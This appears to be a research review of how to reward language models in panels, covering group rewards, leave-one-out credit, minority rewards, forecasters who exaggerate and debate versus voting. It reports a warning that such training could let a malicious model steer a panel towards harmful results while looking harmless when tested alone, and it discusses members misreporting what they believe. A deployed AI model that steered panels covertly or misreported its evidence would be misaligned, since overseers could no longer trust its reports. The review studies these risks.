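The group reward produced the best panel in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and protocol. It tied in one and lost in two, both debates. Its average gain over the untrained model was 4.8 points with LLM-Blender, 4.0 with debate and 5.4 with SLM-MUX. The gain in debate was only 1.1 points more than the gain from training the model for its own accuracy.

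Many of the individual results are uncertain. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the 95% confidence interval for the new panel's score lay entirely above the untrained panel's score. For the averages, the interval lay entirely above the untrained panel's average under all three protocols.

Training for standalone accuracy usually helped the panel too. GRPO improved the panel in 19 of the 24 combinations and DAPO in 21. But on multilingual questions, DAPO raised the model's own accuracy by 6.2 points and lowered the SLM-MUX panel's by 3.6, leaving both at 82.0%. On the same questions, GRPO raised the model's accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered the panel's by 2.6.

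The group reward also improved the model's own score in 21 of 24 cases, and two of the three protocols produced models that performed better alone, on average, than either model trained for its own accuracy. Part of the panel's gain may therefore come from having a more accurate member, but that can't explain all of it, because the model that imitated successful runs improved almost as much on its own and added little to the panels.

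#### New problems and partners

To check whether models had learned only habits that suit one dataset, Feng and colleagues took models trained on mathematics and drug design and tested them, without further training, on 40 olympiad problems and 103 computational biology questions. On the olympiad problems, training for standalone accuracy lowered the panel's score by 20 points with GRPO and 25 with DAPO. The group reward raised it by 7.5 points, or three more problems solved, and raised the score on the biology questions by 4.8 points. The model trained with the group reward also improved panels under two protocols not used in its training.

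The researchers then retrained the model with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 as partners. The group reward raised the panel's score from 17.4 to 25.4 on graphics code and from 4.4 to 5.5 on ranking genes. All four alternatives made the panel worse at ranking genes. So a relatively small model could contribute to a panel of much stronger ones, at least on these two tasks.

#### How the model's behaviour changed

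Feng and colleagues didn't report how often the model disagreed with its partners before and after training, but they measured how often the panel was wrong on questions that the model answered correctly alone. This share fell from 4.7% to 4.0% with LLM-Blender, from 5.1% to 3.6% in debate and from 4.9% to 3.7% with SLM-MUX. After training, the panel was still right on 11% to 18% of questions that the model got wrong alone.

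Two chemistry questions show that training could make the model disagree with its partners less or more. On the first, the untrained model disagreed with three partners who were all right, and the panel adopted its wrong answer. After training, the model agreed with them. On the second, the untrained model gave the same wrong answer as two partners. After training, it agreed with the one partner who was right, and the panel gave the correct answer. The model's response to that question also shrank from 34,350 characters to 4,059, so the fuser had less to read.

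In another example, the panels had to count the ways to arrange the letters of BANANA "up to the symmetries of the word". The untrained panel treated the letters as a bracelet and answered 6. The panel with the trained model treated them as a line that can be read in either direction and gave the correct answer, 30. Feng and colleagues suggest that training changed how the model frames a problem for its partners. But the same training raised the model's standalone accuracy on this dataset from 54.7% to 69.0%, so the model may just have become better at such questions.

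### Giving separate credit to several learners

Three recent methods estimate each agent's effect separately when several agents learn together. They differ in how they estimate what would have happened without that agent.

#### Running the task without the agent

Li and colleagues measure a Thinker's contribution by comparing the answer it produces jointly with a Solver to the Solver's answer alone. They can't measure the Solver's contribution by removing it, because there would then be no answer, so they reward the Solver with a mixture of the joint and solo scores.

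Results were again mixed when the two agents used different base models, an Olmo 3 model and a smaller Qwen model. This method did better than a group reward on three sets of mathematics problems and worse on two. The largest gain was 7.5 points, from 72.5% to 80.0%, which is only three problems on a test of 40. All these results come from single training runs.

The researchers also checked whether the trained Solver used the Thinker's message. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models they tested, so the message helped somewhat, though the Solver could answer most questions without it.

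#### Hiding one agent's work

*Who Deserves the Reward?* presents a method called SHARP for systems in which a planner divides a question among workers that use tools such as web search. One 8-billion-parameter model serves as the planner and all the workers. After a run, the method hides one worker's part of the record, scores the result again, and credits that worker with the drop in score. This credit is a leave-one-out contribution, despite the "Shapley" in the method's name, because the method never averages over smaller teams.

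The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' positive contributions. Every agent also receives the group reward and a reward for making valid tool calls. Hiding each worker in turn requires an extra round of scoring for each worker. The other agents also keep whatever they learned from the hidden worker, which can make that worker look less useful than it was.

SHARP averaged 32.6% across four benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, the strongest method that used only a shared reward. The gain was 3.8 points on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, but only 0.2 points on another benchmark. On MuSiQue, crediting only the planner raised accuracy from 47.0% to 47.6%, crediting only the workers raised it to 48.0%, and crediting both raised it to 50.8%.

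The share of worker calls that harmed the result fell from 5.5% to 4.4%, while the share that helped rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. More than four fifths of calls therefore still had no measured effect. A leave-one-out reward gives all of those calls zero, so it doesn't separate the good work from the bad among them.

#### Predicting the effect from past runs

*COSAC* avoids extra scoring by learning to predict the team's score. In its simplest form, it assumes that each of $K$ agents adds a separate amount:

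$$\hat f(a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\varphi_k(a_k).$$

Here $a_k$ is what agent $k$ did, and $\hat\varphi_k(a_k)$ is the estimated value of doing it. A regression on a batch of completed runs supplies these estimates. The method then asks how an agent's action changed the expected result, given everything that earlier agents had done:

$$A_k=\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_1,\ldots,a_k]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_1,\ldots,a_{k-1}].$$

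$R$ is the team's score. If a team's expected score were 0.6 before its reviewer acted and 0.8 afterwards, the reviewer's credit would be 0.2. To estimate these expected scores, the method generates several continuations by the later agents and scores them with the fitted formula. This requires more text generation but no additional tests of the team's real output. By contrast, the replay method in *The Trace Is the State* has to score every alternative ending.

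The benefit of *COSAC* grew with the size of the team. In a simulated game with two agents, a plain group reward fell 0.116 short of the best possible result, slightly better than *COSAC*, which fell 0.125 short. With ten agents, the group reward fell 0.125 short and *COSAC* fell 0.102 short.

In small tests with language models, four agents answered ten science questions in sequence, and they learned faster on average with *COSAC* than with the group reward. When the team earned its reward for agreeing on the correct answer, the final score was 0.91 with *COSAC* and 0.84 with the group reward. When the reward depended on each agent's own correctness, the group reward led slightly, 0.92 to 0.90.

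In a coding test, four agents planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised programs for ten tasks. *COSAC* again learned faster, but one task accounted for 81% of the average gain. The two methods reached the same final score in 22 of 30 runs.

The simple formula can also mislead when agents' effects depend on one another. In a game where two agents succeed only if both choose even numbers or both choose odd ones, the value of each agent's choice depends on what the other chooses. Learning with separate values left a shortfall of 0.144, compared with 0.104 for learning from the group reward. Adding a value for every pair of choices reduced the shortfall to 0.084. Panels of critics have the same kind of dependence, but the number of combinations grows quickly as agents are added.

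### Using leave-one-out to find weak members

An overseer who only wants to find a weak or indispensable member may not need Shapley values. Lu and colleagues tested systems of four to six agents on planning, office work, research and programming. Leave-one-out identified the most important agents as well as methods that test many combinations, at between a half and a twelfth of the cost.

*Agent That Matters* found leave-one-out similarly reliable in MetaGPT, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. The system depended heavily on its product manager, while its quality-assurance engineer added almost nothing or made results worse. Distinct roles probably make leave-one-out more reliable, because agents with different jobs are less likely to hide one another's contributions.

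Leave-one-out is less dependable for ranking models that do the same job. For a pool of four small models, Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between leave-one-out contributions and exact Shapley values, but only 0.42 between the two rankings. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the leave-one-out contribution has a weight of one quarter in the Shapley formula for a pool of four. Leave-one-out scores were also usually lower than Shapley values, as expected when members overlap. The scores could help an overseer notice a harmful member but would be a rough basis for paying suppliers.

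Measuring what an agent adds still requires removing it and running the system again. Lu and colleagues tried to avoid the rerun by asking a language model to predict what would happen without the agent. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the system failed. GPT-5.4 was no more reliable than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

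### From checkable answers to oversight

The training experiments all used tasks with an outside check, such as a known answer, a set of program tests or laboratory data. A model could earn a group reward only by improving the panel's performance on that check. Overseers often want panels for tasks that have no such check. None of these studies trained critics to find flaws in another model's work, or tested whether panel members honestly reported what they had found.

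Under a group reward, a model can be rewarded for a run in which its own answer was wrong. This didn't make the model less accurate alone in the experiments by Feng and colleagues, but their protocols also gave it little incentive to withhold a correct answer. By contrast, on a panel where any objection rejects an answer, a critic can sometimes improve the panel's decisions by ignoring its own evidence. The task in Feng and colleagues' experiments was also easier because the model's partners were fixed, so it never had to adapt to others that were changing at the same time.

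Feng and colleagues warn that the same training could help an attacker. A malicious model could learn to steer a panel towards harmful results while looking harmless on its own, so an overseer who tested each member separately might not notice the problem.

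## What have studies of forecasters and simulated groups found about such rewards?

The language models trained to improve a group's result mostly worked with partners that never changed. But when every member of a group adapts to the same reward, rewarding each member's accuracy can make the group less accurate, because it leads them all to rely on the same evidence. Researchers have studied this problem, and rewards that might solve it, in simulated crowds, forecasting tasks and group games.

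### Which evidence agents choose to watch

Mann and Helbing tested the minority reward in a simulation of a large crowd that predicts yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a company will increase its profits. Many independent factors affect the outcome. Let $x_i$ be +1 if factor $i$ points to yes and −1 if it points to no, and let $\beta_i$ be that factor's importance. The outcome is

$$Y = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big).$$

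Each agent watches one factor and votes the way it points. If $\rho_i$ is the share of agents watching factor $i$, the crowd's prediction is

$$\hat Y = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i \rho_i x_i\Big).$$

The crowd is always right if agents watch each factor in proportion to its importance. Agents with lower rewards imitate agents with higher rewards, so more agents come to watch the factors that bring the highest rewards.

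Suppose five factors have importance 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The first factor agrees with the outcome 81% of the time, more often than any other. If every correct vote earns the same reward, all agents end up watching that factor, so the crowd is also right 81% of the time. Spreading attention equally over the five factors would raise this to 87.5%, and spreading it in proportion to their importance would raise it to 100%.

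A minority reward moves the crowd towards that ratio, because agents earn most from the evidence that best corrects the crowd's mistakes. While everyone watches the first factor, all agents vote the same way and none earns a reward. An agent who switches to a factor of importance 2 earns a reward on 19% of questions, because that factor points the right way every time the crowd is wrong. An agent who switches to a factor of importance 1 earns a reward on only 12.5%.

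Mann and Helbing ran the simulation with up to 10,000 factors. They compared the minority reward with an equal reward for every correct vote and with the market reward, which correct voters share equally.

| Reward | What agents end up watching | Crowd's accuracy with 10,000 factors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reward for each correct vote | Almost all watch the most important factor | about 51% |
| Market reward | The most important 10% of factors | about 65% |
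| None, with attention fixed equally | Every factor equally | about 80% |
| Minority reward | Every factor, in proportion to its importance | close to 100% |

The first figure is low because even the most important of 10,000 factors barely affects the outcome. The market reward does little better, partly because it hardly distinguishes votes the crowd needed from votes it didn't. When attention is spread over thousands of factors, the share of correct votes is always close to half. The market reward for a correct vote is $1/0.495 = 2.02$ when 49.5% of the crowd is right and $1/0.505 = 1.98$ when 50.5% is right. The minority reward is given in full in the first case and not at all in the second.

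Mann and Helbing conclude that real stock and prediction markets may neglect many weak sources of information. Their simulation is limited evidence for this, since real traders can combine several sources and bet more when they are more confident.

Once attention matches importance, the crowd is never wrong, so no agent can be right against a wrong majority and the minority reward falls to zero. The crowd then stays stable because no agent gains by switching. If attention drifts away from importance, errors return, and so does the reward for correcting them. But an overseer who paid suppliers this way would owe them nothing for a panel that is never wrong. The simulations avoid this problem by rescaling rewards so that the average agent always receives the same amount.

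The agents choose only which factor to watch and always vote as they observe, so the simulation rules out false dissent by assumption. A voter who also chose its vote could vote against the expected majority in the hope that it is wrong. Mann (2022), in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, studied a related reward that is smaller for choices that are already popular. In theory, it can restore the accuracy predicted by the Condorcet jury theorem. Mann warns that such schemes must penalise inaccurate predictions, or at least not reward them, because otherwise people have a reason to state a unique opinion whether or not it is accurate.

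### Rewarding a push in the right direction

The minority reward treats all correct votes against a wrong majority alike. A reward called feedback also takes account of how strongly a member pushed the group. Guocheng Wang, Qi Su, Long Wang and Joshua Plotkin proposed it in *Individual incentives that promote collective intelligence* (2025), and Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, give the formula:

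$$\pi_A = Y_A\,(Y - \hat Y).$$

Here $Y_A$ is member $A$'s opinion, $Y$ is the truth and $\hat Y$ is the group's prediction. Suppose the truth is 10 and a group of 100 predicts 9 by averaging its members' opinions. A member with an opinion of 3 earns a feedback reward of 3 × (10 − 9) = 3. If that opinion were zero instead, the average would fall to 8.97 and the squared error would rise from 1 to 1.061. The opinion's marginal contribution is the difference, 0.061, which is about 2/100 of its feedback reward. This ratio is approximately the same for every member of a large group, so feedback rewards can be used to estimate marginal contributions with little computation, provided that removing a member means setting its opinion to zero.

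Feedback does not reward a member for being close to the truth. In this example, an opinion of 20 receives twice the reward of an opinion of 10, even though 10 is the correct answer. As members imitate those with higher rewards, the average rises until the error disappears, at which point the rewards also disappear.

In a yes-or-no vote, feedback is zero whenever the group is right. When the group is wrong, members who were right gain and the others lose, so feedback works like a minority reward with a penalty for joining a wrong majority. Wang and colleagues report that populations with this reward reach near-perfect accuracy on problems like Mann and Helbing's, where the factors' effects add together. Rewarding personal accuracy leads the same populations to watch only the most predictive factor.

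#### When factors interact

A single vote can't solve some problems, whatever the reward. Suppose the right answer is yes when two factors point the same way and no when they point in opposite directions. If each voter watches one factor or none, the total vote is $c + ax_1 + bx_2$, where $c$ comes from voters who ignore both factors. The two possible totals when the factors agree have the same average, $c$, as the two when they disagree, so the first pair can't both be positive while the second pair are both negative, as a correct vote would require.

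Voting in layers can solve this problem. One group votes yes only when both factors are positive, another votes yes only when both are negative, and a third always votes yes. The majority of the three groups is then always right. The third group is necessary even though its vote contains no information about the question.

Wang and colleagues found that a two-layer population still did no better than chance with plain feedback, which credits or blames members for the final result even if their own group's verdict was never in doubt. They then rewarded a member only when its group's vote was close enough that removing the member's opinion, or adding a second copy of it, could change the group's verdict. With this reward, about 10,000 agents in 101 groups reached 92% to 97% accuracy on four two-factor problems.

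Harder problems needed more layers, with rewards only for members who could affect the verdict at every layer above them. On a problem with six interacting factors, the best arrangement reached 57% accuracy with two layers, 87% with three and 90% with four. But extra layers make rewards rarer, so the population learns more slowly.

These agents have more freedom than Mann and Helbing's because they can learn to vote against the factor they watch or to ignore the evidence. But they have no beliefs apart from their votes, so the simulation cannot show whether a reward would lead an informed member to misreport what it believes.

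### Forecasters who exaggerate to help the group

Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, studies forecasters who can report something other than their best estimate. When forecasters have some evidence in common, each one sensibly uses it, so an average of their forecasts counts that evidence several times.

Suppose two forecasters share a signal of 40. One also sees a private signal of 60, and the other sees a private signal of 70. All three signals are equally reliable, and the forecasters have no other information. The best estimate from all the evidence is (40 + 60 + 70)/3 ≈ 56.7.

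| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal | 40 | 40 | |
| Private signal | 60 | 70 | |
| Honest best estimate | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |
| Exaggerated report | 53.3 | 60 | 56.7 |

If both forecasters report honestly, the shared signal gets half the weight in the average instead of a third. If they earn a reward for the average's accuracy, each does better to give two thirds of the weight to the private signal. The average then equals the best pooled estimate. For $N$ forecasters with one private signal each, all as reliable as the shared signal $s$, forecaster $i$ should report

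$$\frac{1}{N+1}\,s + \frac{N}{N+1}\,t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the private signal. Averaging these reports gives every signal a weight of $1/(N+1)$. With nine forecasters, each should give the private signal nine tenths of the weight, compared with half in an honest report.

Peker proves that these reports form an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster can improve the group's expected accuracy by changing only their own report. The proof assumes that everyone knows how many forecasters there are and how reliable the signals are. Other equilibria exist, so in practice the forecasters might fail to coordinate on one.

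The exaggeration improves the average but makes the individual reports less accurate. An overseer who took the second forecaster's 60 as an honest estimate would overestimate that forecaster's belief by 5 points. An overseer who knew the shared signal could ask for honest reports and then correct the average. Since each honest report is halfway between the shared signal of 40 and the forecaster's private signal, reports of 50 and 55 reveal private signals of 60 and 70. If the group's score used the corrected estimate, forecasters would no longer need to exaggerate. An overseer who doesn't know the shared signal can try to recover it with some of the methods Peker reviews, which involve asking forecasters to predict one another's reports.

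#### The coin experiments

In two online experiments, Peker tested whether people notice the problem. Participants predicted how many heads a biased coin would show in 100 flips. They all first saw the same ten sample flips, and some also saw ten private ones. For example, if six of the shared flips and seven of the private ones were heads, the best estimate was 65.

In the first experiment, 321 participants each predicted the results for ten coins. Some earned a bonus for their own accuracy. Others earned a bonus for the accuracy of a crowd made up of themselves and 4, 9 or 29 computer players that only repeated the shared evidence. For the coin above, the four computer players in a crowd of five would all predict 60, so the participant would have to predict 85 to bring the average to 65.

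Participants who earned the bonus for their own accuracy did not exaggerate on average. Those in crowds of 5, 10 and 30 moved their forecasts 4.5, 6.5 and 3.8 points further towards the private evidence than this group did. The differences between crowd sizes were not statistically significant. Most people who exaggerated did so by less than the ideal amount, and few did it consistently. The task also limited how much they could exaggerate. With a shared signal of 30 and a private signal of 60, the ideal forecast in a crowd of ten would have been 180 heads out of 100.

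The second experiment used only people. Each expert saw both sets of flips and joined nine people who had seen only the shared flips. Experts who earned a bonus for the crowd's accuracy moved their forecasts 3.4 points further towards the private evidence than experts who earned a bonus for their own accuracy. But they also moved towards the shared evidence more often than the experts in the first experiment had, perhaps because human partners were less predictable.

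#### Prizes for the best forecast

A contest with one prize could also encourage forecasters to rely more on private evidence, because those who make the same forecast may have to split the prize. A 2013 analysis by Lichtendahl and colleagues, which Peker cites, found that this can improve the average forecast in large crowds. In small crowds ties are less likely, so forecasters have less reason to differ from their rivals.

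Peker's second experiment included contests among ten experts that paid £18 for the closest forecast. On average, these experts moved no further towards their private evidence than experts who earned a bonus for their own accuracy. They departed from their best estimates more often, but almost as often in the wrong direction as in the right one. In a panel of ten, a contest may therefore add noise without correcting the weight given to shared evidence.

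A contest won by the closest forecast can favour risky forecasts. If ten equally good forecasters compete, each wins about 10% of the time. One of them could win more often with a forecast that is usually far off but has a 15% chance of being the closest.

*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* treats risk-taking as a possible benefit. In its example, researchers choose between a safe approach, which scores 1 or 7 with equal probability, and a risky one, which scores 0 or 20. They keep their score only if nobody beats it. In equilibrium everyone chooses the risky approach, and the chance that at least one person scores 20 rises with the number of researchers. However, the example favours risk from the start because the risky approach also has the higher average score, 10 against 4. Contests make more sense when the overseer can recognise and use the single best result, as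 with code that must pass a set of tests, than when the overseer averages a panel's answers.

### Do people copy less when they share a reward?

Peker's forecasters could not see one another's predictions, but members of many groups can see and copy what others do. Two experiments with people tested whether a group reward makes them copy less.

Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, asked 141 people in 23 groups to mark locations on a map of London. Everyone answered each question twice, and on half the questions they saw the group's average position before answering again. Depending on the condition, people earned entries in a prize draw for the accuracy of either their own answer or the group's average.

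Bazazi and colleagues found that when people were rewarded for their own accuracy, seeing the average answer drew their answers towards it and increased the group's error, with a probability of 99.6% that the error increased. With the group reward, the probability that seeing the average increased the error was 69%, and there was little evidence that answers became less diverse.

Finding a clear effect under one reward and an unclear effect under the other does not show that the two effects differ. Across all questions, there was no strong evidence that the type of reward changed the group's error or its diversity. The results are consistent with group rewards reducing harmful copying, but do not show that they do.

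Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024), in *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*, had 160 people in groups of four search a virtual world for coins. A player could look for a new patch of coins or join one that another player had found. In some rounds the coins lay in 5 rich patches, and in others the same number lay in 15 poorer ones. In half the groups, players earned money for the group's total, and in the other half for their own coins.

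When patches were rich, players who more often copied others by joining them at a patch collected more coins themselves, but groups collected more when fewer players crowded into the same patch. Players with individual rewards collected 8.4 fewer coins when patches were rich than when they were poor, while players with group rewards did equally well in both cases.

The direct evidence on copying is less certain. With rich patches, players with individual rewards were 6 percentage points more likely than those with group rewards to join a patch they had seen someone else using, but the 90% interval ran from 3 points less likely to 16 points more likely. Deffner and colleagues also used a statistical model to infer from players' movements when they had decided to follow someone. By this measure, players with individual rewards were 4 points more likely to switch from exploring to following,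 with an interval from 0.2 to 7 points. Group rewards also seemed to need time to work, since they clearly improved performance when players faced rich patches for a second round in a row, but not in the first round of the experiment.

Someone who joins a patch takes coins that another player could have collected, while someone who copies a map answer takes nothing from others but adds less independent information. A panel of models that read one another's answers is more like the map experiment.

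Both experiments compare individual rewards with group rewards, and neither tests a minority reward or a payment for marginal contribution. Bazazi and colleagues doubt that minority rewards would work as the simulations suggest, because people would first have to work out which opinions were in the minority. This concern is reasonable for people who plan their answers, but it applies less to simulated agents or models in training, which can learn from payments made after the vote.

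### Applying the results to AI models

All of these studies measure success against something the researchers know or will find out, such as where a place is on a map or how many times a coin lands heads. Mann and Helbing explicitly exclude questions whose answers never become known, but those are often the questions an overseer needs a panel for.

An overseer who doesn't know the answer might treat the panel's majority verdict as the truth. No member would then earn a minority reward, and feedback would always be zero, because the majority could never count as wrong. Market rewards and equal rewards for accuracy would go only to members who voted with the majority, which would encourage conformity rather than protect useful dissent.

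Even when the answers are known, a panel of AI models differs from a simulated crowd because it is smaller. Mann and Helbing's result requires many more agents than factors, so that attention can match each factor's importance. Nine agents are enough for the example with five factors, since three can watch the first factor, two can watch each of the next two, and one can watch each of the last two, but nine could not cover 10,000 factors. This limit is less severe for language models because each can consider many factors at once, but several models can still overlook the same evidence.

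Simulated agents also learn differently from models trained by reinforcement learning. They imitate agents that earn higher rewards, which resembles an overseer replacing weak models with copies of stronger ones, whereas reinforcement learning changes a model's own behaviour. The reward in the layered simulations may still work for AI models, because Wang and colleagues show that it estimates how changes in a member's opinion would affect the final verdict. Standard methods for training neural networks calculate the same kind of quantity.

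People in the experiments read how they could earn a bonus and adjusted within minutes. Unless someone describes the training reward to a language model, the reward changes the model's behavior only over many attempts. The human results therefore do not show whether a group reward would reduce copying between models, or how quickly.

Peker's argument about exaggeration does not depend on members understanding the reward. If models share much of their training data, that data can act like the shared signal, and an average of their honest forecasts will give it too much weight. Training the models to make that average accurate would then favour reports that overstate each model's private evidence. This differs from manufactured disagreement because real evidence supports the direction of each report.

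## Does debate between models add information that a vote does not?

A vote uses only the answer each panel member reached alone. In a cooperative debate, members also read one another's reasoning, so they can use important information that only one of them found. If they do, an overseer who rewards each member only for its own answer overlooks what it contributed to the others' answers.

### A round of cooperative debate

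The debate method comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023). Suppose five copies of a model receive the same math problem.

1. Each copy writes out its reasoning and an answer without seeing the others' work.
2. The system sends each copy the question again, together with its own response and the other four, and asks it to use them as advice in revising its answer.
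3. The copies may repeat this revision for several rounds, each time reading the latest responses.
4. A majority vote on the final answers settles the result.

A plain vote skips the revisions and uses the answers from step 1. A debate can beat a single model even if the exchange between copies doesn't help, because the final vote combines several answers and every copy gets another attempt at the question. To test the exchange itself, researchers have to compare debate with a vote on the first answers, and ideally also with copies that revise their answers without seeing the others'.

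### Why the first vote may do most of the work

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate among five copies of a small model with a vote on their first answers, using seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
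| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Much of the vote's lead over debate comes from two sets of mathematics questions. On one of them, simple arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with a vote and 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other five sets, Qwen scored 1.3 points higher after two rounds of debate than with a vote, while Llama scored 1.4 points lower.

Some earlier evidence for debate may be an artifact of how researchers extracted the models' answers. On school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% with an older extraction method. When Choi and colleagues told the models to state their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

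They explain their results by modeling each agent's belief as an urn of balls. Suppose a question has two options, and each of five agents has an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one ball for each. If four answers were right, the urn holds seven right balls out of ten. If two were right, it holds five out of ten. On average three are right, which gives six out of ten, or 60% again.

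In general, let $p$ be the share of right balls, $S$ the number of balls and $n$ the number of answers the agent reads. The expected share in the next round is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{next}}] = \frac{Sp + np}{S+n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Debate may move the agents towards the right answer on one question and away from it on another, but in this model it does neither on average.

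Debate can make the final vote less accurate. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five agents have read the same answers and hold the same new belief, which may have moved up or down by chance. Their errors are now correlated, so their five votes carry less information than before, and the second vote is right 66.7% of the time, averaged over the possible first answers.

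The result assumes that the agents start with the same beliefs, that each reads every answer, and that each answer counts equally. Choi and colleagues show that an individual agent's belief need not be a martingale if agents read only some of the others' answers or start with different beliefs. But even with different starting beliefs, the group's combined belief stays the same on average if every agent reads every answer and all the urns are the same size.

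More importantly, the model makes the simplifying assumption that agents count answers and ignore the reasoning behind them. It therefore leaves out the main reason to expect debate to help, which is that sound arguments might persuade more often than unsound ones. It also predicts that the agents' average accuracy stays level from round to round. This was roughly true on most of the question sets, but on formal logic Qwen's average fell from 49.4% to 40.5% between the first and fifth rounds.

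Debate can beat a vote if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues showed this by using the answer key to stop agents from changing a correct answer. After five rounds, Qwen's group accuracy was 82.9%, six points above the vote. An overseer without the key can't do this. When the researchers used the majority's answer in place of the key, debate's accuracy rose to 76.3% at best, slightly below the vote.

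In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the urn model but let answers stated with more confidence add more balls. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. If the three right answers in the example add two balls each and the two wrong answers add one each, the urn holds nine right balls out of thirteen, or 69%. Whether debate helps therefore depends on whether real models give more weight to right answers.

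### Debate against simpler methods

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine tasks with four models, comparing each method with a single answer from the same model prompted to think step by step. No debate method was significantly better than the single answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and task.

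With GPT-4o-mini, a vote among several step-by-step answers from one model beat the debate method of Du and colleagues on six of the seven tasks that allowed a vote. Some of that gap may come from the debate instructions, which did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Adding that request improved the method's results.

Zhang and colleagues then mixed two models, choosing GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B at random for each response. The original debate method averaged 76.7% with this mix, compared with 74.3% with GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9% with Llama alone. This comparison doesn't include a vote among the two models' first answers, so the gain may come from mixing models rather than from their discussion. On the seven tasks that allowed a vote, the mixed debate averaged 80.0%, while a vote among GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers averaged 80.4%.

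#### Reconsidering without the others

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated the effect of reading other agents' work from the effect of a second attempt. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. When the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

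| Second attempt | Average copy right, disputed questions | Group vote right, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidered alone | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Saw the others' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Saw answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

On the disputed questions, the copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered without seeing anything from the others. More than half of the changes made after seeing the others' answers came from copies that also changed their answer when they reconsidered alone. Counting every change after a debate as an effect of discussion would therefore overestimate that effect.

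Reading the others' reasoning made individual copies of a model more accurate than reconsidering alone did, but it made the group's vote no more accurate and used 57% more tokens. It corrected 107 of the group's answers and made 107 right ones wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the vote's accuracy is −0.59 to +0.59 points, so a large benefit is unlikely in this setting. The test covered only a single round between copies of one model, and debate between different models might add more information.

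#### A task where debate helped

Debate produced much larger gains on logic puzzles in Wu, Li and Li (2025), *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*. The models had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Teams, usually of three models, first solved the whole puzzle separately. They then discussed one character at a time, revised their answers and voted on each role. A supervising model, such as GPT-5, broke ties.

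On puzzles with four characters, the group completely solved 17.3% before the debate and 69.3% after it. With eight characters, the share rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. The vote before the debate was an unusually weak baseline, since the average member alone solved 35.3% of the four-character puzzles. Voting on each role separately can combine parts of different solutions into one that doesn't work. But the average member also improved, reaching 77.1% after the debate.

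The main comparison did not include models that reconsidered each character without debating, so some of the gain may come from working through the puzzle again in small steps. These puzzles still suit debate because a model can check a proposed solution against every character's statement. Models can therefore adopt an answer because it is correct, which the urn model does not allow. Many multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows a fact, and another model's argument may give it no way to check the answer.

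### How conversation removes useful differences

Agents can correct one another only if at least one of them is right and the others accept its answer, and each condition often fails. Hao and colleagues looked at cases in which one of five copies of a model was wrong and kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. None of the other four copies was right in 49% of these cases, and most of the four were right in only 11%.

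They also used the answer key to control how many of the other four agents were correct. When none were, the agent that read their answers was correct 5.6% of the time. This rose to 14.0% with one correct agent, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct agent, which would earn a minority reward, therefore seldom persuaded the agent that read its answer.

Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if a copy keeps its answer when it reconsiders alone but switches to another copy's answer after seeing it. This happened in 29% of the cases where the copy kept its answer alone. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Conformity therefore made individual answers slightly more accurate overall, but it also made the copies more alike.

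Reasoning can spread errors as well as correct them. In another test, one other agent presented wrong answers to questions that researchers had selected because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came alone and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but wrong explanation. The explanation raised adoption from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. These rates are higher than in ordinary debates because of how the questions were selected, but they show that a message's influence is a poor measure of its accuracy.

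Weaker models were especially likely to stay with a wrong majority in the logic puzzles. Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases where it began in a wrong majority, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 3.6%. Models that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time.

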